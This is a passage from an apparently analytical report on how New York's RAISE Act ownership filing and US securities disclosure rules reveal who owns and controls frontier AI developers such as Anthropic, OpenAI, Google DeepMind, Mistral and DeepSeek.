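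The statement gives the developer's name and trading names, its main address and New York offices, three contact people and its owners. It lasts two years. A developer must renew it sooner if a frontier model changes owners or if any of the information changes materially. The law does not define a material change or set a deadline for reporting one.

The department divides the cost of running the scheme among the developers "pro rata", but does not state what the shares are proportional to. If the scheme cost $5 million a year and ten companies filed, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If shares were based on revenue, the two or three biggest companies would pay most of the total.

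### Which holders a developer has to name

A private developer must list every person or entity that beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only current holders of 50% or more.

Dunmere is an invented private developer in which every share has one vote. An investment fund owns 27%, a chipmaker 26%, a foreign government's wealth fund 11% and a pension fund 4.9%. Staff and small investors own the rest, none with more than 2%. The last column of the table applies the British threshold of more than 25% for comparison.

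| Holder | Stake | In the New York filing while Dunmere is private | In the New York filing after it joins the stock market | Above Britain's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fund | 27% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chipmaker | 26% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Government wealth fund | 11% | Yes | No | No |
| Pension fund | 4.9% | No | No | No |

While Dunmere is private, New York learns about more of its holders than a British-style register would, including the foreign government's fund. Once its shares trade publicly, the New York list is empty. The drafters may have expected securities filings to disclose ownership from then on.

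The pension fund could still appear in the filing as a past holder. Suppose it owned 6% until Dunmere issued new shares to other investors in 2025. The fund sold nothing, but its stake shrank to 4.9%, so it belongs on the list until 2030 as a former owner of 5% or more. Developers that raise money every few months dilute their early backers quickly, and some will have more past holders to report than current ones. The list also includes holders who sell just before a filing.

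An investor cannot safely stay below the threshold by splitting its stake, because the act's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If a fund manager held 27% of Dunmere through six funds of 4.5% each, the office could treat the funds as one holder. If the investment fund and the chipmaker agreed to vote together, they would hold 53% between them, and the office could argue that they belong on the list even after Dunmere goes public.

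The definition of "person" covers companies, partnerships and any other *nongovernmental* organisation, which leaves a gap for foreign governments. Current holders are "persons or entities", so a government that owns shares directly should appear among them. Past holders are only "persons", so a government that has sold its shares might be left out. A state wealth fund set up as a company would count in both lists.

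Since New York accepts entities, Dunmere can list the investment fund by name, and the filing will not show who manages the fund or whose money is in it. The word "beneficially" should stop Dunmere from naming a nominee, but a fund is more than a nominee, and the section does not require anyone to identify the people behind it. The EU's rules would make Dunmere look for any human being who owns or controls enough of the company through the fund or the chipmaker.

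The law also requires a list of holders, but not the size of each holding. An official could receive the three names in alphabetical order and not know which holder has 27% and which has 11%. The office can fix this itself, because the statement must contain whatever information the office requires. Davis Polk, a law firm, also reads the act as letting the office ask for more.

### Fifteen percent of the equity, sixty percent of the votes

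Now suppose Dunmere's founder owns 15% of the company, taken from the part that belonged to staff and small investors, and each of the founder's shares has 8.5 votes. For every 100 shares there are 212.5 votes, and the founder has 127.5 of them, or 60%. The investment fund still owns 27% of the equity but now has less than 13% of the votes.

While Dunmere is private, the founder is on the list whether ownership is measured by equity or by votes. After it goes public, the list depends on what a "fifty percent or greater interest" means. The founder then has 15% of the equity, so the list is empty if the interest is a share of the equity. If it is a share of the votes, the founder is the only name on the list. The act defines 16 terms, including "property" and "model weight", but neither "interest" nor "beneficially own".

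A regulator who wanted the founder's name could point out that American securities law treats anyone who can vote or sell a share as its beneficial owner. But that definition only identifies who owns each share, not whether to count shares or votes. The purpose of the act might be a better argument, since who can give a developer orders matters more to the safety of its AI models than who will receive its dividends.

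The equity reading fits the wording better. People normally say that someone with 15% of the shares owns 15% of a company, however many votes the shares have. The drafters also used control to define an affiliate, and could have used it here. On this reading, a public developer would normally name somebody only if it were a subsidiary, and would then name its parent company.

The same uncertainty affects investors who hold something other than shares. A loan that converts into 12% of Dunmere's stock next year might count as an interest, and so might a partner's right to a tenth of its profits. But parties with power and no stake would not appear in the filing, such as Larkmoor's cloud company or a foundation that appoints a developer's directors but owns none of its shares.

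The filing rule is also unclear for private developers with a publicly traded parent. If a publicly traded company owns 70% of a private developer and a venture fund owns the other 30%, the developer must list holders of 5% or more because it is private, which means both owners. It must also list holders of 50% or more because its ultimate parent is publicly traded, which means only the parent. As written, both requirements apply. Filing both lists would be the safe course, but the developer's lawyers could argue that the requirement for public parents replaces the other one, so the venture fund need not be listed.

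### A thousand dollars a day

A developer that does not file, or that does not correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any part of the fee it owes. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing.

A year of penalties comes to $365,000. The smallest company the law can cover, with annual revenue just over $500 million, takes in that much in less than six and a half hours, and a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue does so in under ten minutes.

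The attorney general can seek a larger penalty, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, if a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document". Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, counts a missing disclosure statement as such a failure. That reading is reasonable, although section 1428 refers to filing a statement and the penalty clause refers to transmitting a document. Even a $3 million penalty is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered.

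The strongest sanction may be the ban on operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The RAISE Act does not specify how to enforce the ban. But a much older state law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that keeps breaking the law, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) reproduces a RAISE Act clause that preserves existing remedies. A judge asked to cut off millions of New Yorkers from a widely used model over a missing shareholder's name would probably give the developer several chances to file first. Even so, the threat of a court order is far more serious for a large company than a daily fine.

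All of these penalties fall on the developer. An investor has no duty to tell the developer who is behind a holding, and the section gives the developer no power to find out. In Britain, a company can eventually freeze the shares of a holder who ignores its questions, and in Slovakia, a beneficial owner who stays silent can face a fine. If the chipmaker held its 26% through an offshore company and refused to explain it, Dunmere could file whatever it knew and truthfully tell the office that it had asked.

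The section also does not require anyone to check a filing. Checking would be easier for the office than for Companies House, because the office will deal with a handful of companies instead of millions. If the form asked for a copy of the developer's shareholder register, one official could compare each list with it. Insiders could also help. Slovakia's register law protects whistleblowers, but Davis Polk notes that New York's act does not.

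### Whether anyone outside the office will see the list

The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, without the contact details of the people each developer has named. The law does not specify whether the owners' names appear on the list.

The law's exception for contact details suggests that the office may publish who owns each developer, although the most natural reading is that the public will see only a list of companies, without their shareholders. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, another law firm's summary, roughly follows that narrower reading. But a plain list of company names would contain no contact details, so the exception would have no effect, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a law some effect. Owners are among the four kinds of information that go into a statement, and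 contact details are the only kind the office is barred from publishing.

The legislature's findings slightly help the argument for publishing the ownership statement. The bill text from the New York State Senate describes mandatory disclosures as necessary to inform "the government and the public", but that sentence is about safety information, and the findings don't mention owners. The act lets developers redact trade secrets in the safety documents they publish but has no similar provision for the ownership statement. The drafters either expected the statement to stay with the office or did not consider whether it would be published.

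The office can settle the matter with a rule. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), it may consider further "reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency. It could publish who the owners are, ask for each holder's share of the votes or define "interest". According to Davis Polk, the office has to give notice of new rules and invite comments on them, so developers and campaigners could both respond. Until then, what the office learns depends in practice on the form on the portal.

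People can request the ownership filings without waiting for a rule, because New York's Freedom of Information Law opens state agency records to the public unless an exemption applies. The RAISE Act creates exemptions for incident reports and for assessments of the risks of a developer's internal use of its models, but not for ownership statements. The same bill introduced the exemptions and the ownership filing requirement, so the drafters evidently knew how to exempt a filing.

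The general exemptions would still apply. An agency can refuse to release commercial information if publication would substantially injure a company's competitive position. It can also withhold information to prevent an unwarranted invasion of privacy or a danger to life or safety. The commercial test is harder for companies to meet than the federal one that protects the Pentagon's contractors. Dunmere would have to explain how a rival could hurt it by learning that an investment fund, a chipmaker and a government wealth fund own its shares. It might argue that rivals would approach the same investors, but investors of that size are usually well known in the industry.

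An individual with a 6% stake would have a better case for keeping their name private. Privacy and safety count for more when the name belongs to a private person who has no role in running the company. The Court of Justice had the same concern about minority shareholders in Latvia. A reporter who asked for Dunmere's filing would probably get the names of the funds, perhaps with some individuals' names blacked out. If the developer objected, the request might end up in court, which could take a long time.

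### Where the clause came from

The ownership filing was a late addition. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Hochul signed it on 19 December but had already agreed with lawmakers to replace much of it. In a memorandum issued with her signature, she criticized the bill for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she first signed, available on Public.Law, has six sections, none about owners. The replacement bill, introduced on 6 January 2026, repealed those sections and added ten new ones, including section 1428. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

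The rewrite mainly aimed to bring New York's law closer to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers the same companies. Both laws now use the same computing and revenue thresholds and require the same safety plans. New York also cut its maximum penalties for safety violations to a tenth of what they had been. But the rewrite created a new difference between the states, because New York requires developers to disclose their large shareholders, while California's law has no ownership filing, as Morrison Foerster points out.

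The drafters seem to have adapted an older law about registering something that has an owner. The section refers three times to "such owner" without having mentioned one before, and switches from filing a statement to "the time of registration". The wording affects who is listed, because past holders are those who had 5% of "such owner or its predecessors". If the owner is the developer's parent company, the list covers the parent's former shareholders but not the developer's own.

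The federal government could still block the act. About a week before Hochul signed the first version, President Trump issued an executive order that, according to Davis Polk, included possible lawsuits against states over "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws. Wiley also sees tension between the act and the administration's wish for a single federal law. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York kept preparing through the autumn, and on 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws.

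If a court struck down part of the act, the rest would survive, because the amending bill requires judges to limit any such ruling to the part in dispute. The ownership filing would probably be among the easier parts to defend, since states have long required companies to register and name the people responsible for them. A company forced to publish its views on catastrophic risk, by contrast, can argue that the state is dictating its speech. That argument would be stronger against section 1428 if the office decided to publish the owners.

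Congress could do more damage by overriding state AI laws in terms broad enough to cover section 1428. The RAISE Act lets the office accept a federal standard in place of its own rules on incident reports, but not in place of its rules on ownership. The Treasury's register would not replace the lost filings, since the large American developers were exempt from it even before the 2025 rule.

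## What a stock market listing discloses

New York asks a listed developer to name only its holders of 50% or more, but federal securities law makes listed companies publish a good deal about their owners. To go public, Anthropic had to publish agreements it had kept private for years. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and investors paid about $119.5 billion for stock in the public offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Anthropic (2026).

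### What a prospectus must contain

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. For a first listing this is usually Form S-1, and most of it is the prospectus, the document that buyers receive. Besides accounts and a long list of risks, SEC rules require four things that bear on ownership:

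- a table of everyone who beneficially owns more than 5% of any class of *voting* shares, and of what the directors and top executives hold;
- dealings above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, one of those 5% holders or a close relative has a material interest;
- the rights attached to each class of share, with the company's charter;
- copies of material contracts, with some exceptions for ordinary business.

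The SEC defines a beneficial owner as anyone, including a company, who can vote a share or decide to sell it. This definition distinguishes control from financial interest more clearly than most ownership registers do. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that two charities with Anthropic shares have given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, irrevocable proxies to vote those shares. Amodei therefore counts as a beneficial owner under the SEC's definition, even though the charities keep the shares' value.

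The SEC does not check that the ownership table is true, and the cover of every prospectus carries a warning to that effect. The rules rely on lawsuits instead. If a prospectus contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). Directors and banks can defend themselves by proving that they investigated, so their lawyers go through the shareholder records before publication. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the public offering, including a few from existing holders. If a false statement came to light and the price fell $10 below what buyers had paid, claims could reach about $11 billion. By comparison, New York's penalty for a false ownership filing is $1,000 a day.

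### Five classes of share

The first public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October with the price and number of shares left blank. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, two days before trading began. Both describe the same five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
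| A | The public and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company whose members are seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
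| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, excluding the extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Together, these two of the largest outside shareholders have 28% of the economic value and no ordinary vote. FTC staff had already seen press reports that the stakes carried no votes, and the filing confirms this.

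A fund that bought a tenth of the Class A shares would get just under 5% of the general vote. Even if every other Class A holder voted with it, the founders would win.

Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's share structure to those of other companies that give insiders extra votes. But Zuckerberg's extra votes at Meta belong to shares he owns, so his power falls as he sells them. The Anthropic founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from a share with no economic value, and it stays at 50.1% when the company issues more stock. They could sell nearly everything they own in Anthropic and still outvote all other shareholders.

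The listing also settled who counts as a founder for this purpose. Dina (2026) noticed in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, long described as a founder, is not among the seven. Anthropic replied that it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

Neither the founders' company nor the Trust holds equity, so New York's list for Anthropic may well be empty unless the state also counts voting rights.

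### Who the Trust answers to

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the Trust fills the other four. Zinner notes that one of those four needs an additional approval. Because the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, the Trust's power is formally the more important of the two.

The Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's directors, has five places for trustees, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the company's board. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They hold no shares, as Anthropic (2026) explained in July when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined them. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the latest appointment five days before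 the first public filing.

Sources disagree on whether this amounts to control. Kahn's headline calls it the trust that controls the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, because they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust would be in charge only once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, at least for a real conflict, and I think most lawyers would agree. The Trust can use its power only as long as the founders and employees tolerate it. The employees are also not neutral, since they work for two of the founders and, according to Rijo, lose their special voting shares if they go to a rival.

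The Trust can also lose its board majority without anyone overruling it. In early October one of its four seats was empty, so it had chosen only three of the six directors in office. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

The prospectus also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a firm in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such firms are exempt from some rules on independent directors. The label alone does not settle who controls Anthropic, because a Trust picks four of its seven directors.

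### What was already public

An outsider could have learned a fair amount before October. Companies incorporated in Delaware file their charters with the state, and loops used Anthropic's to work out who elected each director. As a listed company, Amazon has its own duty to report, and Fortune (2026) found in an April filing that Amazon's Anthropic stake consisted of $42.2 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $32 billion of non-voting preferred stock. The accounts of listed investors are often the best source on a private developer.

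The charter gave shareholders no way to get rid of the Trust without its consent, so loops reasoned that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was private. The investors' rights agreement, which probably gave one director special powers, was also private. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still called the Trust opaque. Four days later Anthropic filed 33 exhibits, including both agreements and the one between the founders.

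Several details thus became official and public at about the same time: the percentages held by Amazon and Google, the founders' 50.1%, the membership of their company, and the terms of the main supply and financing contracts. Reporters had learned of the plan for founder votes earlier, but no public document contained it.

The timing of disclosure favoured Anthropic. American rules let a company go through the SEC's review in private, as long as it publishes the document at least 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June, and its papers stayed private for 147 days. Buyers then had 23 days, from 26 October until the company set its price, to read more than 330 pages and the exhibits. Private review has a reasonable purpose, since it lets a company abandon its listing without having shown its accounts to competitors.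 But it also means that the public sees the governance terms only when they are nearly final.

### Suppliers who lend and buy shares

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC paid $26 billion for Class N shares in the private sale. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, according to Zinner.

Part of this money had already been promised. Google had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion, subject to conditions. It paid about $10 billion for shares, which left up to $10 billion on offer. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips arrived and went into service, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that. Anthropic got the cash sooner and with fewer conditions, but adding the share sale to the earlier promises would count about $12.5 billion twice.

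Broadcom's contract is stranger, and Rijo gives the fullest account of the exhibits. A subsidiary of Anthropic leases computing equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Instead of cash, it can give Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom therefore both leases equipment and lends to Anthropic, and since November it has also owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, roughly 0.1% of the company. That stake is too small to meet the ownership threshold in any law described so far, and it matters less than the lease and the debt.

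These contracts matter more than most because of their size. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments at the end of the third quarter and revenue of $17 billion for that quarter. Anthropic also earns money through the cloud companies, whose online marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The article quotes Anthropic describing Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

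This is much more than the FTC's staff could publish in January 2025, when they blacked out many of the terms of such partnerships. But it shows only what the partners are allowed to do. As Zinner points out, a supplier's right to withhold money is not evidence that it has used that right to press for anything.

### What stays blacked out

Large parts of the commercial agreements are redacted. SEC rules let a company leave out a term that is not material and that it normally keeps private. Until 2019, the company usually had to ask the SEC first. Now it can redact the term without asking, but SEC staff can later request the full text and object to the redaction.

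The missing terms include the price of each unit of chips, the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's money and the revenue targets that unlock Google's. Withholding the prices is easy to justify, since they would help competitors and other suppliers at Anthropic's expense. It is harder to argue that the revenue targets are immaterial. A reader learns that Google can hold back billions if Anthropic sells too little, but not how close the company is to that point. Anthropic could answer that, with well over $100 billion in cash, no single condition matters much to investors. That may be right, but somebody worried about Google's influence over a competitor would still want the targets, which shows the limits of a test based on what investors need.

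Materiality also depends on the size of the reporting company. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the 10 November version of Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 SEC filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and counted 18 relationships. Both sides named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Only Anthropic named the other party in eight, only the partner did in four, and neither did in two. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, named Anthropic but is not mentioned in the prospectus, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it. That contract is enormous for Akamai but makes up about 1.3% of Anthropic's commitments.

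The analysis comes from a small newsletter, and another reader might count the ties differently. But as a developer grows, it can leave larger contracts undisclosed.

Two companies that disclose the same relationship can account for it differently. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion. According to the same newsletter's *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026), the notes entitled Amazon to a fixed 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price. The number of shares is the figure to use when working out how much of Anthropic belongs to Amazon.

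### The 5% rule after a listing

A prospectus describes a company at one point in time, but once the shares trade, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed class of *voting* shares must report it publicly. An investor who may want to influence the company files a long form, Schedule 13D, within five business days. It covers where the money came from, what the investor plans to do and any agreements about the shares. Passive investors file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, and often have longer to do so. Investors who agree to act together count as one.

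A pension fund that buys 6% of Anthropic's Class A shares must file, and its holding will become public within weeks. Amazon holds 14.6% of all the stock, but its shares don't vote, and the rule expressly excludes non-voting classes. The table of principal holders that Anthropic will have to publish each year is also limited to voting shares. The company may continue to give figures for Amazon and Google, and Amazon's own accounts will still show an investment of that size. Under the rules as written, though, the largest economic interest in the company could rise or fall by several percentage points without any ownership filing.

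The 5% rule leaves out non-voting shares because Congress wrote it in 1968 to warn shareholders and managers about secret takeovers, and nobody can take over a company by buying shares that don't vote. Congress was not considering investors who also sell the company its computers.

A listing may also disclose foreign governments' stakes, though indirectly. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar joined Anthropic's funding round of September 2025. Anthropic named them in its announcement but did not give the size of their stakes, and a holder of 4.9% need not appear in the ownership table. But managers with more than $100 million in American listed shares must report every holding each quarter, however small, and several sovereign funds do. If these funds hold Class A shares, the public may soon see how many.

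Pooled funds are a harder problem. When a fund passes 5%, the filing names the manager who decides how to vote and when to sell, and whoever controls the manager. The fund's investors decide neither, so they are not beneficial owners under the SEC's definition. A foreign official with half the money in a fund that owned 8% of a developer could therefore go unnamed. Omitting the official is usually right if the aim is to show who gives the orders. But if the official has a private understanding with the manager, the filing is false in the same way as Reyes's cousin's filing.

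### SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax

xAI reached the stock market before Anthropic in 2026, as part of its owner, the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI's earlier investors included Qatar's sovereign fund. A developer that lists as part of a larger company discloses less about its backers. If an investor swaps 10% of a private developer for shares in a parent worth five times as much, it ends up with 2% of the parent and no longer appears in the table of large holders. The investor may have less influence over the AI business after the swap, or it may keep its influence through a contract that the parent considers too small to mention.

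Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of general-purpose models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong's 5% rule is much like the American one, with a deadline of three business days. But a listed company in Hong Kong can demand to know who is behind a shareholding, a power that Anthropic does not have. The exchange also expects a prospectus to describe each investor who bought in before the listing, including those with stakes far below 5%.

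The disclosure threshold matters for Zhipu because investment funds tied to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into it in early 2025. If three city funds held 4% each, none would pass the threshold, and readers would have to decide whether to treat the three cities as one owner. The Hong Kong and American rules combine such stakes only if the holders have agreed to act in concert, and a national government may be able to coordinate the funds without an agreement.

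When MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, its stock name carried a W, which marks companies whose founders have extra votes. Hong Kong limits extra votes more tightly than Nasdaq does. A founder's share may have at most ten votes, and at the time, the founders as a group had to own at least a tenth of the company. Anthropic's Class F share, which has half the votes and none of the equity, could not have met those conditions. A Hong Kong listing therefore ties control more closely to ownership, which makes a list of shareholders more informative there than in New York.

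### Extending the duty to private developers

These disclosures depend on a company choosing to sell shares to the public. A private American company that raises money from wealthy investors and institutions usually files only Form D, a short notice that gives the amount raised and names the company's directors and executives but not its investors.

Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a private company can come under the full duty without listing if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Moini traces how Congress raised the threshold in 2012 from 500 holders of any kind and largely stopped counting employees who had received shares as pay. Holders are counted by the names on the company's books, so 300 people who invest through one vehicle normally count as a single holder.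 The pooled funds that obscure who owns a developer therefore also help to keep it out of the reporting system.

Moini proposes to keep the existing reports and change what triggers them. A company would have to report once it passed a size threshold, such as a level of valuation, revenue or capital raised, even if it had few shareholders and was not listed on an exchange. Each year it would file audited accounts, a table of large holders, its dealings with related parties and its material contracts. Under the present rules, its large voting shareholders would have to file too. Strauss and O'Reilly's complaint that outsiders cannot see the borrowing and circular deals behind the AI boom points towards the same remedy.

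The usual objection to such rules is the cost of reporting, which is a weak objection for these companies. Audits and lawyers cost a large company some tens of millions of dollars a year at most, and Anthropic took in more than that every working day of the third quarter. The cost would be a much heavier burden for a laboratory with big investors and no sales, which New York's revenue test leaves out. A revenue threshold would exempt such a laboratory here too, while a valuation threshold would cover it. But valuations are a shaky basis for a legal duty, because they come from a handful of private deals, often with special terms, and a company could avoid setting one by raising money as loans.

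Trade secrets deserve more weight. Anthropic's filing included its contracts with Broadcom, Google and Amazon with the prices blacked out, and investors still bought the shares. A company that reports without listing would have the same right to redact, but it could not easily hide its total commitments and margins. From these, a competitor could learn something about how fast the company can grow and how low it can set its prices. Listed developers already reveal this, so extending the rule to their private competitors would remove an advantage of staying private.

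Another objection is that public reporting brings pressure to please investors every quarter, which a developer with a safety mission might want to avoid. Moini's version weakens this objection, since shares that do not trade have no price to fall. Lawsuits would remain a risk, and they might make a developer vaguer about the dangers of its products.

The proposal is also less urgent than it was, because three of the four companies Moini names as examples (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta's AI division) now belong to listed groups. It would still cover developers that stay private or return to private ownership, but it would miss many foreign ones, because the SEC generally exempts foreign companies with fewer than 300 American shareholders.

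To show who controls a developer, the present forms would need two changes before anyone extended them. The table of large holders would have to include those without votes, and the test for disclosing a contract would have to cover whether it gives the other party a say over the developer, as well as whether it matters to an investor. The SEC could probably make the first change itself. The second would require it to judge influence for its own sake, which Congress has never asked it to do, and a company could fairly ask why the agency that protects shareholders should do this.

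## The rules applied to four developers

Imaginary developers such as Larkmoor make the rules easy to compare, but real developers have more complicated ownership and control. A charity controls OpenAI, Google DeepMind is part of a listed group, a state investment bank owns shares in France's Mistral, and the founder of China's DeepSeek owns most of it. The same rule can identify the right party for one of these developers and nobody for another.

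### Who owns them and who pays

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and set up a company in 2019 to raise money. In an October 2025 reorganisation, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

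Seven of the Foundation's eight directors at the time also joined the company's board, and one of the seven was due to leave it within a year. Most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are therefore company directors themselves.

Shareholdings in OpenAI have changed since then. Alice Chambers's *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership* gives both 27% and 32.5% for Microsoft; the higher figure excludes the effect of recent funding rounds. By the end of June 2026 Microsoft had about 25%. The Japanese investor SoftBank put in another $30 billion in three instalments during 2026, bringing its total to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI also announced $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and up to $50 billion from Amazon, most of it subject to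 conditions. More dilution is likely, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks about a private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more.

Google DeepMind's ownership is simpler. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its own AI laboratory in 2023. Outsiders can invest only by buying shares in Google's parent, Alphabet. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Google supplies the money, the data centres and many of the chips. DeepMind spent years asking for a legal structure that would give it more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

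Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% and received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which advises the company. The press estimated at the time that each founder held around 8%. Nvidia, several American venture funds and the public bank Bpifrance also hold shares. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks, including Bpifrance, to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre near Paris.

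DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its research and computers. Company records in early 2025 showed that Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, controlled about 84% of DeepSeek, mostly through a partnership. In spring 2026 the press reported talks with outside investors, whose investment would reduce that share.

### What each rule would show

The table applies the rules as they stood in December 2026. "Probably" marks a result inferred from the rule and the known facts, without an entry to confirm it.

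| Rule | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Mistral | DeepSeek | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK register | Probably no owner | Alphabet or a British company below it | Probably no owner, if it has a British company | Nothing without a British company | Anyone |
| EU registers | Probably managers of its Irish company | Probably managers of a local company | Probably its president, as a manager | Nothing without an EU company | Authorities, banks and vetted readers |
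| State-aid database | Only aid to its own EU companies | Only aid to its own EU companies | Grants above €100,000, but not Bpifrance's shares | Probably nothing | Anyone |
| US contractor question | The Foundation | Alphabet | Probably no owner | The partnership above it, if it ever bid | Anyone |
| New York filing | The Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank and perhaps others | Alphabet, or nobody | None unless it passes both size tests | Probably none | Not yet settled |

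The British answer for OpenAI is odd, because OpenAI's website explains plainly who is in charge. OpenAI's *UK Tax Strategy* (2025) describes OpenAI UK Ltd as an affiliate of the American company OpenAI L.L.C. In 2024, Companies House's *Company Overview for OPENAI UK LTD (14367667)* listed that American company among the officers. CorpSignals' *Openai Uk Ltd*, a page on a site that repackages company data, lists no owners.

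The site may have missed a filing, but the rules could well produce that blank. OpenAI L.L.C. is foreign and unlisted, so the British company cannot name it and has to look for whoever holds a majority stake above it. That is the Foundation, which appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group. The Foundation is also foreign and unlisted, and it has no shareholders. Its directors act together and none of them can choose most of the others, so the British company finds nobody it can register. A false declaration that there was nobody to register would look the same.

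DeepMind's entry should at least contain a name. The chain of owners can stop at a company whose shares trade on Nasdaq, so the chain from DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company, ends no higher than Alphabet. Page and Brin never appear in it, but a reader who gets as far as Alphabet can find their votes in its annual filings to American investors. The register and the filings are both free, and together they give a good answer about who controls DeepMind. DeepMind's 2019 accounts at Companies House add that another Google company had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, which is better evidence of who kept the laboratory going than any entry about its owners.

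Readers who qualify for access to the EU's registers may learn less. If no founder holds 25% of Mistral or controls it otherwise, the French entry names a senior manager, normally the president. Going by Transparency International's test, a journalist would wait around 20 days to learn the chief executive's name, and the entry would not show ASML's 11% stake. Mistral's articles of association could be more useful, because French companies have to file them with the commercial registry, where anyone can read which classes of share carry special rights. Shareholder agreements stay private.

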